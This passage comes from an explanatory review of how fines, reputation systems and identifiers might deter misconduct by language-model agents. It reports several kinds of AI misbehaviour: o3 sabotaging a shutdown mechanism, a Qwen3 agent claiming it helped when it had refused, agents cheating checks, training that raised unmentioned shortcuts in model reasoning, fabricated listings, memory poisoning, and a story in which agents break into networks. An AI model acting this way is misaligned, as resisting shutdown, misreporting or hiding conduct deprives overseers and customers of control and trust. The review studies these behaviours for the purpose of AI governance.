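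In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, by contrast, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) wrote the response to punishment into the agents' instructions. Eight agents running on Llama-3-70B met in groups of four at a café or a pub and split the bill equally, which gave each an incentive to order the expensive meal at the others' expense. Each agent followed one of four assigned strategies. A "reluctant cooperator", for example, ordered the expensive meal until another agent punished it, and the cheap one from then on. A "moralist" always ordered the cheap meal, and punished both agents that ordered the expensive one and agents that left them unpunished.

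After each round, an agent compared its results with those of a randomly chosen agent and might copy that agent's strategy. A formula set the probability of copying:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(other agent's payoff − own payoff))

An agent two points behind the agent it was compared with would switch to that agent's strategy 88% of the time, and one two points ahead would switch 12% of the time. When the prompts stated no amounts for the punishments, reluctant cooperators took over. When punishment took three or six times as many points from the punished agent as from the punisher, strategies that always cooperated took over instead. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues infer that, without stated amounts, the language model had set penalties too small to matter.

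The language model in these simulations carried out the strategy it had been given, and a formula determined the rest of the outcome. The model never decided whether a penalty was worth avoiding. Each of the six simulations ran only once, for ten rounds. The work shows that a language model can follow a script about punishment and that stated amounts affect a simulation built around payoffs, but not that a bigger threat would make an unscripted agent behave better.

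### Why the results differ

Much of the evidence from peer punishment concerns how agents punish, not how they respond to being punished. GPT-4o's failure to punish anybody is not evidence of whether a fine would have changed its contributions. In the Cournot market, a program did the punishing. It cost the firms nothing to run, followed fixed rules and never punished a firm for being too competitive. Groups of agents that must punish each other may get poor results even when every member would respond to a well-targeted penalty.

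The agents also had different information. A firm in the Cournot market could read about its penalties immediately before each decision. This may matter more for language models than for people, since in Anthropic's replays of its cybersecurity incidents, a reminder lost much of its effect within a few steps. The Qwen models also responded to facts stated in the prompt. The largest one contributed roughly half a token more for every extra token the prompt attributed to the other players, and it gave more when the game had no fixed end. But it kept contributing its usual amount in nearly every test that announced the final round, when a calculating player would have stopped. If an agent reacts to what it reads and infers little beyond that, a penalty it has to work out for itself will probably have little effect.

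The studies also differed in the goals they gave the models. The Cournot prompts told the models to maximise profit, so a fine worked directly against that goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately set no such goal, and neither did the neutral prompts that produced Teo's punishment results. A model in those games might treat a loss of tokens as only a change in the score. This suggests that a fine is most likely to work on a deployed agent whose task is to make or save money, and may do very little to one that is trying to get code accepted.

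The generation of the model may matter too, but these experiments can't isolate its effect because the tasks also differed. The firms ran on models from 2025, while the Qwen and Llama models are older. In the public goods game, more reasoning often meant less generosity. That makes agents' goodwill less dependable, but it could make sanctions more useful, because Becker's theory describes agents that weigh gains against penalties. The same ability would also help an agent avoid detection or, as o1-mini did, choose a setting without sanctions.

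All of these models are now well behind the leading ones, which misbehave less often to begin with on at least some tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, a security startup that measures how often agents cheat to pass a check instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models cheated more than 10% of the time. The tests involved no sanctions, so the figures are a baseline for future tests of deterrence.

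Such tests need many more runs when cheating is rare. A standard trial would need about 55 runs with a threat and 55 without to detect that the threat halved a cheating rate of 50%, but about 5,800 of each if the initial rate were 0.8%. Researchers could use scenarios that tempt the models more strongly, but the models may recognise those as tests more easily.

*Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of the Google model, offers one sign that a recent model can consider a bad outcome for itself when reasoning about what to do. It quotes a line in which the model considers hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into software. The model writes that it must not, because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This reads like deterrence by bad publicity, but one line of written reasoning can't establish that the prospect changed what the model did.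 Anthropic's investigators had already found that such reasoning can be a poor guide to a model's conduct.

### What penalties in training can show

Developers penalise models constantly during training, and Google has estimated what can happen when training acts directly on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's approach to safety for the model, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details. Google analysed a small existing training run, separate from any production model. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common,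 and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, it would have taken 126 by the end, about 46 of them silently. Someone who judged the model only by its vocabulary would have seen a great improvement. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the vocabulary stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

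The run shows what can happen when training puts pressure on what a model says about its own conduct. It is not evidence that language models fear sanctions, because training changes the weights whether or not the model expects it. An announced fine for admitting to a shortcut would also give an agent a reason to keep quiet, but finding out whether a model would act on that reason requires a test that puts the threat in the prompt and keeps the weights fixed. Google avoids training against the monitors that read its models' written reasoning because it wants that reasoning to remain useful for catching misbehaviour.

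Training could also make later threats more effective. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training agents on profit minus an institution's penalties, so that they learn from experience how enforcement reduces profit. It is doubtful that the lesson would carry over to places without a visible enforcer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated freely on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things only by telling it that it would be graded and putting a grader in plain view.

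That study rewarded bad conduct instead of penalising it, so the parallel is imperfect. But if penalties generalise in the same way, an agent trained under fines might behave better only where it can see an enforcer.

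## When does a reputation keep an agent honest?

In the Cournot market, a program with access to every firm's output imposed the fines. Most places where AI agents work have no such enforcer, but they may have a reputation system, which can show others whom to trust and can also deter misconduct. Customers can use a record to avoid an agent even if it doesn't care about its rating. But the record deters misconduct only if losing business would deprive the agent of something it wants, and the agent considers this before it acts.

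In the games that *SODE* (2026) reports, language models cooperated more with partners that had high public scores, so they were using the record. There was also some evidence that they acted to protect their own reputations when others could observe them. Reasoning models distinguished more sharply between good and bad partners than instruction-tuned models did.

### How much others need to know

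Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, review the theory of how reputation can sustain cooperation among strangers. In their basic model, people meet in pairs, and one of them, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never return the favour or retaliate. A donor may still help so that others will help it later, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. It can last only if

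q > c/b

where q is the probability of knowing another player's record. Nowak and Sigmund first published this condition in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998).

Suppose that everyone helps unless they know that the recipient has refused to help others, and let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. A player who always helps loses c as a donor and gains b as a recipient, for a net gain of b − c. A player who never helps loses nothing and still gains b from any donor who doesn't know its record, which averages (1 − q) × b. Helping is the better policy when b − c > (1 − q) × b, which simplifies to q > c/b. For example, if c = 1 and b = 4, a helper nets 3. A refuser also nets 3 if a quarter of donors know its record, so q must exceed 0.25 for helping to be the better policy.

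Passing this threshold isn't always enough. Under the simplest scoring rule, any refusal to help lowers a player's score, so players who refuse to help known cheats damage their own reputations. While cheats are rare, players who help everybody do just as well as those who shun cheats, so they can become more common by chance, and cheats can then exploit them. A better rule excuses a refusal when the recipient deserved it. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides such norms into an action rule, for how to treat someone with a given reputation, and an assessment rule, for how reputations change. Nowak and Sigmund describe an analysis of 4,096 combinations of the two, of which only eight sustained cooperation and resisted invasion by other strategies, and all eight excuse justified refusals. A marketplace that marked agents down for declining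 jobs, without considering who had offered them, would likewise penalize agents for refusing to help cheats.

### What a good name is worth

Customers usually pay an AI agent for its work, so the cost of honesty is the profit that the agent passes up by not cheating them. Economists have modelled since at least the early 1980s how future earnings can keep a seller honest, and *Tempting the Agent* applies the idea to AI agents. In a simple version, an agent earns r more per period with a good name than without one, and cheating a customer ruins the name for good. The agent's discount factor, d, is the value it places today on receiving 1 next period. By cheating, it gives up r in every later period, and those losses add up to

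d × r + d² × r + d³ × r + … = d × r/(1 − d)

The agent stays honest if this sum is at least as large as the gain from cheating once. With r = 10 and d = 0.95, its reputation is worth 190, so the agent won't cheat for a gain of 150 but will for a gain of 200.

The discount factor can also reflect the chance that the agent will be shut down. A perfectly patient agent with a 5% chance of being shut down each period has a discount factor of 0.95. If that chance is 50%, the same reputation is worth only 10.

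The value of the name is the loss S in Becker's condition for deterrence, so the name deters less cheating when cheating may go unnoticed. If customers find out half the time, a name worth 190 deters cheating only for gains of up to 95. Customers may also forgive the agent. If they return after ten periods, the agent loses only about 76, even when discovery is certain.

A better reputation also raises the gain from cheating, because customers entrust more money to the agent. Suppose the 10 it earns each period is a 4% fee on 250 of customers' money that it handles. If it stole the money, it would gain 240 more than its fee, which exceeds the 190 that its reputation is worth. Doubling its business wouldn't help, because its reputation would then be worth 380 and the theft would bring in an extra 480. A 5% fee would be just enough to keep it honest. A low enough limit on how much of the money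 it could reach would also work.

### Language-model agents with permanent names

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested RepuNet, a reputation system for multi-agent systems (MASs), on 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent described the other agent's conduct, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay in contact. It also assessed its own reputation and could pass gossip to a third agent.

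The agents played three games. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the second, agents chose whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but good for everyone. In the third, an agent could take another's investment and then break their agreement on sharing the proceeds. The table shows average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

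| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| RepuNet without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The prompts described half of the agents as altruistic and half as self-interested. If everyone played equally often, the altruists alone could not account for cooperation rates above 50%, so some self-interested agents probably changed their behavior. But RepuNet also let agents drop bad partners, and the cooperators formed clusters that shut defectors out, so the results reflect both better behavior and better choice of partners. Writing an assessment of its own reputation may also have reminded an agent to protect it, and agents without RepuNet didn't get that reminder.

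*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called ALIGN, whose prompts described every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. Nine agents running on the same model played the donation game from Nowak and Sigmund's theory, in which a donor can give up 1 unit to give the recipient 5. Each agent met every other agent once and was the donor four times. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

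In theory, cooperation can be stable in this game if the messages are accurate, everyone reads them, and the discount factor is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. In the main runs, the discount factor was 0.99 and the agents were told that the game would continue indefinitely, although it stopped after 36 meetings. The table shows the share of donors who helped, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, discount factor 0.1 | Gossip, known last round |
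|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0% | 94% | 27% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 24% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode and o4-mini behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, helping when a good reputation would benefit them later and refusing when it wouldn't. This is better evidence of deterrence than a high cooperation rate alone, because gossip was still available when the agents stopped cooperating.

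GPT-4o mini cooperated whenever there was gossip, whether or not a good reputation had any value. RepuNet's main results come from the same model, so they may show it responding to talk about reputation more than calculating what a reputation is worth. Ren and colleagues also got 95% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from two other models, but they didn't vary the stakes.

ALIGN's prompts emphasized the consequences of each choice. Before choosing, a donor read that the recipient's message would be permanent and visible to all, and might affect how others treated the donor later. The prompts also included hints from game theory and a question about whether deviating would raise the donor's total payoff. When Zhu and colleagues removed the hints, DeepSeek's thinking mode and o4-mini still cooperated every time, but Kimi K2's cooperation rate fell from 73% to 46%. Cooperation also depended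 on the game. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with gossip, Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time.

Reputation can give sellers a reason to be honest, and it can help buyers recognise sellers who already are. A simulated market with six sellers and six buyers helps to separate these effects. Sellers chose between high and low quality, and buyers could order an expensive customised product that was worth the extra price only if the quality was high. When agents running on DeepSeek's thinking mode could read public reviews, high-quality production rose from 11% to 99% and customised orders rose from 8% to 95%. The reviews apparently gave sellers a reason to behave better. With o4-mini, high-quality production rose only from 82% to 83%, but customised orders rose from 27% to 72%. Those sellers were mostly honest already, and the reviews helped buyers find this out.

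### When the agent knows the last round

In the last round of a game, a good reputation has no future value, so a purely self-interested player cheats. Reputation is then not worth protecting in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In ALIGN, five of the eight models never cooperated once the prompt gave the number of rounds. The older Qwen models in Teo's public goods game mostly ignored an announced ending, so greater reasoning ability may make this problem worse.

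People are less consistent than the models. According to Nowak and Sigmund, they give more often in early rounds, when their reputation can still earn them something, but some give even when they know nobody will hear about it. The self-interested role in ALIGN's prompts may have suppressed any similar generosity in the models.

Deployed agents can have last rounds too. If an agent learns that its deployer will retire it on Friday, its rating gives it little reason to do Thursday's work properly. A customer could give it a reason by holding back part of the payment until they have checked the work, provided the agent still cares whether the payment arrives.

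### Careless, generous and dishonest raters

So far the threshold for indirect reciprocity has assumed that records are accurate. Suppose instead that raters overlook or praise a share m of all misconduct and wrongly report a share a of honest acts as misconduct. An honest agent then loses help with probability q × a, and a cheat with probability q × (1 − m). Honesty is worth its cost only if the difference, multiplied by the benefit b, exceeds c:

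q × (1 − m − a) > c/b

If c/b = 0.25 and half of all donors know an agent's record, cooperation can survive only if the rates of missed misconduct and false accusations add up to less than 50%. Both errors do equal damage here because each reduces how much an agent's honesty affects the way others treat it.

In RepuNet's energy-saving game, about 90% of the agents' gossip was positive, whereas Ren and colleagues note that people more readily share bad news. Agents that others discussed more often also had higher reputations, so silence may have served as a weak warning. The inflated praise did little harm in RepuNet, where removing gossip reduced cooperation by only two to four percentage points. Agents could judge their partners from direct experience. Customers would depend much more on other people's reports in a large market where most of them deal with strangers.

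No pair of agents met twice in ALIGN's donation game, so reports about other agents mattered more. Some of these reports were plainly false. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent thanked a defector for cooperating, and a Qwen3 agent accused a cooperator of defecting and advised everyone to stop helping it. Cooperation among the strongest models stayed high despite such errors. Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and accused honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they checked public accusations against their own experience.

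Cooperation fell more when donors could report on themselves, even though recipients could still post their own accounts. It dropped from 94% to 15% with Llama 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% with Kimi K2, and from 69% to zero with Qwen3. One Qwen3 donor refused to help but reported that it had helped, reasoning that later players might not know which account to believe. Cooperation remained at 100% with DeepSeek's thinking mode and at 94% with o4-mini.

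Raters also need to agree on what a rating means. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, with no stated meaning, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. It recovered to 99% when the prompt defined 1 as approval. Even with that definition, Qwen3 reached only 36%, about half its rate with written messages.

Customers' honest mistakes can also hurt good agents. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace where language models wrote product listings. Models that competed for sales had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest. The platform couldn't check whether a product was organic or waterproof. It saw only complaints, some of which satisfied customers filed by mistake.

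If the platform lowers reputation in proportion to complaints, an honest seller's reputation settles near

1 − (penalty strength × false complaint rate)/recovery rate

With a penalty strength of 2, a false complaint rate of 5% and a recovery rate of 0.2, a seller who never lied would have a reputation of 0.5, or two and a half stars out of five. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints up to roughly the level that mistakes alone would produce. They also penalise highly rated sellers more heavily because they assume customers scrutinise them less. At the setting they chose, the penalty for a given excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large at the highest reputation as at the lowest. That figure depends on how quickly scrutiny declines as trust rises, which they assumed rather than measured.

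The merchants lied less when lying lost them sales, but the lost sales were not enough without a reminder in the prompt. After a merchant's score fell, a short note told it to watch its reputation and reconsider what might have reduced it. Merchants whose reputation stayed high whatever they wrote received no note and went on fabricating. A placebo note at matched times, a control the Cournot study lacked, did not account for the difference. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not by itself produce the same self-correction in the merchants' reasoning. As with Anthropic's security tests, the timing of a reminder seems to matter.

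### What the experiments keep fixed

The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* says that the benefit of building a reputation depends on the size of the population, how reliably information travels, how many interactions lie ahead, and whether reputation indicates cooperativeness. RepuNet and ALIGN made most of these conditions favourable. They used closed groups of at most 20 agents, and in ALIGN every agent could read every message. That puts q close to 1, far above the 0.2 that the donation game requires. In an open network, records may be scattered across platforms that don't share them, so q could be much lower.

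ALIGN's witnesses also knew at once whether a donor had helped. But someone who hires a coding agent may give it five stars and only find a security flaw in its work months later. In larger populations, the full history also won't fit in a prompt. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about an agent's current partner, which works if those messages are all filed under one name.

In both experiments, each agent also had only one name, and the model and instructions behind it stayed the same. Outside the laboratory, an operator can change what runs behind a well-rated account, or abandon a badly rated one and open another. The good name in the earlier example is worth 190 only to an agent that can't replace it.

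## What exactly would the record or the sanction attach to?

Deployed agents are harder to identify than the players in RepuNet and ALIGN. Arbel and colleagues' *How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030, in which a homeowner lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, others consult a service built on GPT-7, and a group of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the router and looks for nearby access points. The household's Alexa coordinates with them and reports after twenty minutes that the connection could be 60% better.

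Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been using nearby access points, including a defence contractor's, which one or more AI agents got into with default passwords. That is a felony under American law. The trail leads to something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which approved one of the routes, but nobody claims it. The Qwen agents shut down months ago. They had consulted MeshBoost, a mapping service whose operators say that its AIs only relay data. Arbel and colleagues write that the law must answer "Which AI Did It?" before anyone can be held to account. A reader could count anything from one AI actor to several dozen, and the penalty would fall in a different place depending on the count.

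### Six possible targets

Suppose one of the Qwen agents entered the default password. A regulator could sanction any of six things, or a rating system could give any of them a bad mark.

| Target | Who suffers without having done wrong | Who or what escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Everyone else who uses the model | Harmful instructions or tools, which work with other models |
| Instance | Hardly anyone, apart from a user who relied on it | Other copies with the same goal |
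| Persona | Other agents with a similar character | An agent that changes its character |
| Configuration | Deployers who run an identical one harmlessly | A deployer who changes one line |
| Account | A repaired or replaced agent under the old name | An operator who opens another account |
| Owner | An owner who took reasonable care | An owner nobody can trace, and an agent indifferent to its owner's losses |

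A ban on the Qwen weights would affect many people who have never tampered with a neighbour's router. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most agent products ran on three families of models, so a sanction on one set of weights could disrupt a large part of the market.

Deleting the instance is far more precise. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user's conversation partner is a virtual entity tied to one thread of memory, which is roughly what deletion destroys. But the Qwen instances were gone before the FBI arrived, and deletion may matter little to an agent with surviving copies. Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine" to be shut down, rather than "yourself". Models that already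 resisted did so more when the prompt said that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues see this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies, although the models may also have been reacting to more dramatic wording.

A persona is the character that a model plays, such as the helpful assistant called Claude. People may recognise that character easily, but Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, points out that another model or a human parodist can reproduce it, and that one system can persist while its character changes. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, look for personas inside the model, where patterns of activity may fall into distinct regions. A persona could then mean part of a single conversation, or the machinery that produces the same character in every conversation with that model. Beckmann and Butlin ask where a mind might be and leave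 the question open, but for a regulator, the choice between these two meanings could decide whether a sanction affects one user or millions.

The configuration comes closest to what produced the conduct, because it includes the instructions, memory and tools as well as the model. The account is easier to see, but a mark against it applies to whatever agent is using it now. The owner is an attractive target because she has money and can plan ahead, but in the story she did little more than tap "Yes" once.

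### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues split the problem of identifying an AI agent into thin and thick identity. Thin identity links an agent's action to a human principal. Thick identity is a way to distinguish one lasting agent with stable goals from other agents.

Thin identity, which links an agent to a person or company, lets the law reach people who could have prevented a harm. Without it, a victim doesn't know whom to sue for negligence, and a licensing authority can't tell whose agent is practising medicine without a licence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the link to a car's number plate. Somebody must verify the person's or company's identity, then connect it to the agent or its actions. The connection need not be public. An intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when required, for example for a criminal investigation.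 Getting people to cooperate may be harder. Arbel and colleagues note that everyone who uses AI agents risks some liability, so even well-meaning users have a reason to prefer untraceable agents.

Arbel and colleagues also think thin identity is not enough on its own. They imagine a legal system in which only Wal-Mart can be held liable when one of its employees commits murders. The company can screen and supervise its staff, but the employee knows his own plans and can choose not to carry them out. An AI agent likewise makes many decisions that its principal never sees, and checking them all could cost more than the agent saves. A sanction on the agent could help if the agent responds to sanctions and the sanction falls on the right group of programs.

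The record or sanction should attach to the group that shares a goal, as with the twins Anna and Betty. The seventeen copies of Claude could therefore be one agent or seventeen, and nobody can yet reliably tell which. Copies appear and vanish within minutes, models from different companies work together, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, a legal entity that would give groups of agents property to protect, in the hope that the groups would develop stable boundaries.

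A court that can't tell which of two people is responsible can penalise both. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test couldn't show which identical twin was the father, and the court ordered both to pay child support. Sanctioning every copy of a misbehaving agent would follow the same logic, but unless the copies shared a goal, it would mostly hurt users who had nothing to do with the offence.

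Someone who consults a record only to decide which agent to hire doesn't need to know who owns the agent or what its goals are, but she does need some assurance that whatever did the jobs on record will also do the next one. Hu and colleagues argue that AI agents can't provide that assurance.

### The argument that reputation cannot apply

Hu and colleagues describe human reputation as a loop in which a person's conduct shapes their reputation, their reputation affects who will deal with them next, and those dealings lead to new conduct. Drawing on biology, economics and computer science, they list eight preconditions for this loop and argue that four features of language-model agents violate all eight.

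| Precondition | What it requires | Features that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Past ratings and future dealings concern the same entity | Replaceable parts, free copying |
| Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, free copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Replaceable parts, changeable persona |
| Iteration | The same entities interact repeatedly | Replaceable parts, changeable persona |
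| Observability | Others can see conduct or hear reliable reports, and learn from them what to expect | Replaceable parts, changeable persona |
| Memory | The entity and its community both remember | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation hurts its owner | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Social learning | Others see the consequences and adjust | Detachable memory, free copying |

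Hu and colleagues argue that, for people, all eight depend on the body, which persists, suffers, and can't easily be duplicated. An agent has nothing equivalent. Its deployer can replace any part of it and keep the name, and several agents running different models may even operate under one name.

The persona is just as easy to change. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In another study, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster.

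An agent's memory is detachable because it is stored outside the model, where the operator can wipe or edit it. Outsiders may be able to tamper with it too. One attack planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate just by sending the agent queries.

Finally, an agent is very easy to copy, even for someone other than its deployer. A rival can collect a respected agent's answers, train an imitation on them and run it under another name, which Hu and colleagues call "fork laundering".

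Hu and colleagues call such agents "dissociative", after dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have long struggled with how to treat defendants who have the disorder. Under some approaches, each personality is responsible for its own acts. Others treat the personalities as symptoms, and others hold the body responsible. Software agents don't even share a body. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents, and that society should constrain and monitor them in advance instead of rating them afterwards.

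### One name, two configurations

The most immediate practical problem is that an agent can keep its name and record after its configuration changes. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 jobs and drawn ten complaints, a rate of 1%. Its deployer then switches to a cheaper model that draws complaints on 10% of jobs. After 50 more jobs, the published rate has risen only to 1.4%, or 15 complaints from 1,050 jobs. The rate would reach 2% only after the new model had done about 125 jobs. Until then, customers are relying on a record that mostly reflects the old model's work.

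An operator can change an agent's configuration and keep its reputation, which Hu and colleagues call "config-swap laundering". A change can also be innocent, because model providers often update their models without notice. Several existing schemes do little to reveal either kind. ERC-8004, a reputation standard for the Ethereum blockchain, attaches the record to a wallet address, so the operator can replace the agent and keep its ratings. Google's A2A protocol describes each agent with a card written by its operator, and by design hides what runs behind the card. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, identifies the same gap in TRAVOS, an older statistical method for estimating reliability. TRAVOS assumes that behaviour stays the same and does not tie its estimates to the configuration in use.

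### Does "inapplicable" follow?

Companies have reputations even though they have no bodies and their staff, managers and owners change. Arbel and colleagues note that a corporation continues to exist in law even after every part of it has changed. Hu and colleagues argue that a company's reputation still ultimately depends on human bodies, because shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs.

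This reply explains why companies protect their names, but it also weakens the original argument. If shareholders' losses are enough, the bearer of the name doesn't have to suffer, as long as some person does when the name loses value. A deployer who earns a living from a well-rated agent is such a person. Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators accountable works for today's commercial services. They expect it to fail as chains of delegation grow longer and humans lose control, and to fail completely for agents with no human behind them. That is a good reason to insist on thin identity, but it does not show that reputation can't work while there is still an operator to lose business. The comparison with companies is also weak because an agent can change much faster than a company usually does. An AI agent's deployer can make changes every night that are equivalent to a restaurant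 replacing its entire kitchen and keeping its name, which would give diners good reason to ignore last month's reviews.

A deployer can also leave the agent unchanged. Fixed weights make an agent easier to predict, although Hu and colleagues count them against AI agents because a model that doesn't change can't learn from a bad rating. If the instructions, tools and relevant memory also stay the same, past jobs are evidence about similar future ones, even if the rating has no effect on the agent's behavior. Buyers can learn about a car from crash tests for the same reason. After 300 jobs without a failure, a customer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on similar jobs is below 1%. After 3,000 such jobs, the customer can be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%. A human contractor might need years to do 3,000 jobs, but agents can build up this evidence quickly because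 a thousand copies need to do only three jobs each.

Hu and colleagues answer that personas drift even when nobody changes the configuration, that a model may behave well only while someone is evaluating it, and that some prompt exists that will trigger almost any behaviour a model is capable of. These are strong objections to relying on a record to rule out rare or deliberate harm. Three thousand honest small payments are poor evidence of what an agent will do with a very large one, and an attacker's prompt may look nothing like a customer's. The objections are weaker for everyday competence, such as how often a translation agent gets a date wrong. Hu and colleagues distinguish trust in an agent's commitments, which they think impossible, from reliance on statistical regularities, which they call "degraded", though a degraded record can still be better than none.

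Using a record of past behavior may not lead to much better decisions. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) found that giving agents a memory of their peers changed which peers they consulted, but detected no gain in the accuracy of the answers. People and agents can follow a record without benefiting from it, so anyone proposing a rating system needs to show that its scores improve decisions.

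The claim about memory is the easiest to challenge, because a deployer can keep an agent's memory outside the model and supply it in every session. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends storing memory so that it outlasts the model that wrote it, and treating each upgrade as a migration that could lose information when memory is written, retrieved or read. Hu and colleagues object that such a store is somebody else's database, can be edited or poisoned, and is no substitute for learning. They are right, but an agent may not need to learn from experience to respond to a reputation. The strongest models in ALIGN did so with fixed weights, by reading a log of public messages before each choice. A marketplace could keep such a log itself, so that a deployer couldn't delete an embarrassing history.

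Future models may learn continuously, but Hu and colleagues argue that this would replace one problem with another, because an agent that keeps learning also keeps changing, which makes its old record less informative. Given this trade-off, an agent with fixed weights and a well-kept external memory may suit a reputation system better than one that learns all the time.

"Inapplicable" is therefore too strong. The eight preconditions describe a system that both informs customers and disciplines the agent, but a system that only informs customers can do without some of them. Several of the damaging changes are also optional for the deployer. Hu and colleagues accept that RepuNet worked because its identities and configurations stayed fixed. They also propose resetting an agent's reputation whenever its configuration changes, which would make little sense if agents could not have a reputation.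 Their argument does establish, more narrowly, that a rating deserves little weight if it belongs only to an account name and nobody checks what is running behind that name.

### Identifiers that carry a history

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance an identifier with information attached, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance and incident records. An identifier might link to incidents involving that instance, that user, one version of a model or every version. It could also link to a narrower set, such as all incidents in which a particular version of GPT-4 dealt with hospitals. Each instance would carry a link to the one that created it, so an investigator in the home-network story could trace a sub-agent back to the copy that started it. The identifier would also need a digital signature, because any program could have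 written the text "Build 3847.20b".

Hu and colleagues object that an identifier of this kind labels an agent without describing what it consists of. They contrast aircraft, which are physically stable and need recertification after modifications, with agents, which change silently. The criticism is only partly fair, because the identifier that Chan and colleagues sketch has one part for the system and another for the instance. The system part changes if the underlying model changes or a user fine-tunes it (trains it further), and a fine-tuned system's identifier links back to the original. A reloaded conversation keeps its identifier, while two branches of the same conversation get different identifiers with a common ancestor.

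But a new prompt or tool doesn't change the system part. The change might appear in the attached information, if the deployer keeps that up to date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model's properties and risks. The scheme also relies on companies that run AI systems for others. People who run agents on their own machines, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, would need another way to get an identifier. Chan and colleagues leave the details of that to future work.

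### Tying the record to the configuration

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) tries to close the gap with cryptography, by proving that the authorised user is running the registered code. Hu and colleagues consider it the most serious current attempt. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) gives a formula for such an identifier:

identifier = H(program ∥ H(configuration) ∥ user ∥ random number)

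H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that changes completely if the input changes at all, and ∥ means joining inputs end to end. The formula uses a cryptographic commitment to the program, which fixes the code without revealing it. The configuration can include the weights, the prompt template, the tool permissions and the safety policy. When the operator updates the agent, the system hashes the previous version's entry together with a summary of the change and the operator's signature, which links the versions in a chain so that nobody can rewrite the history undetected.

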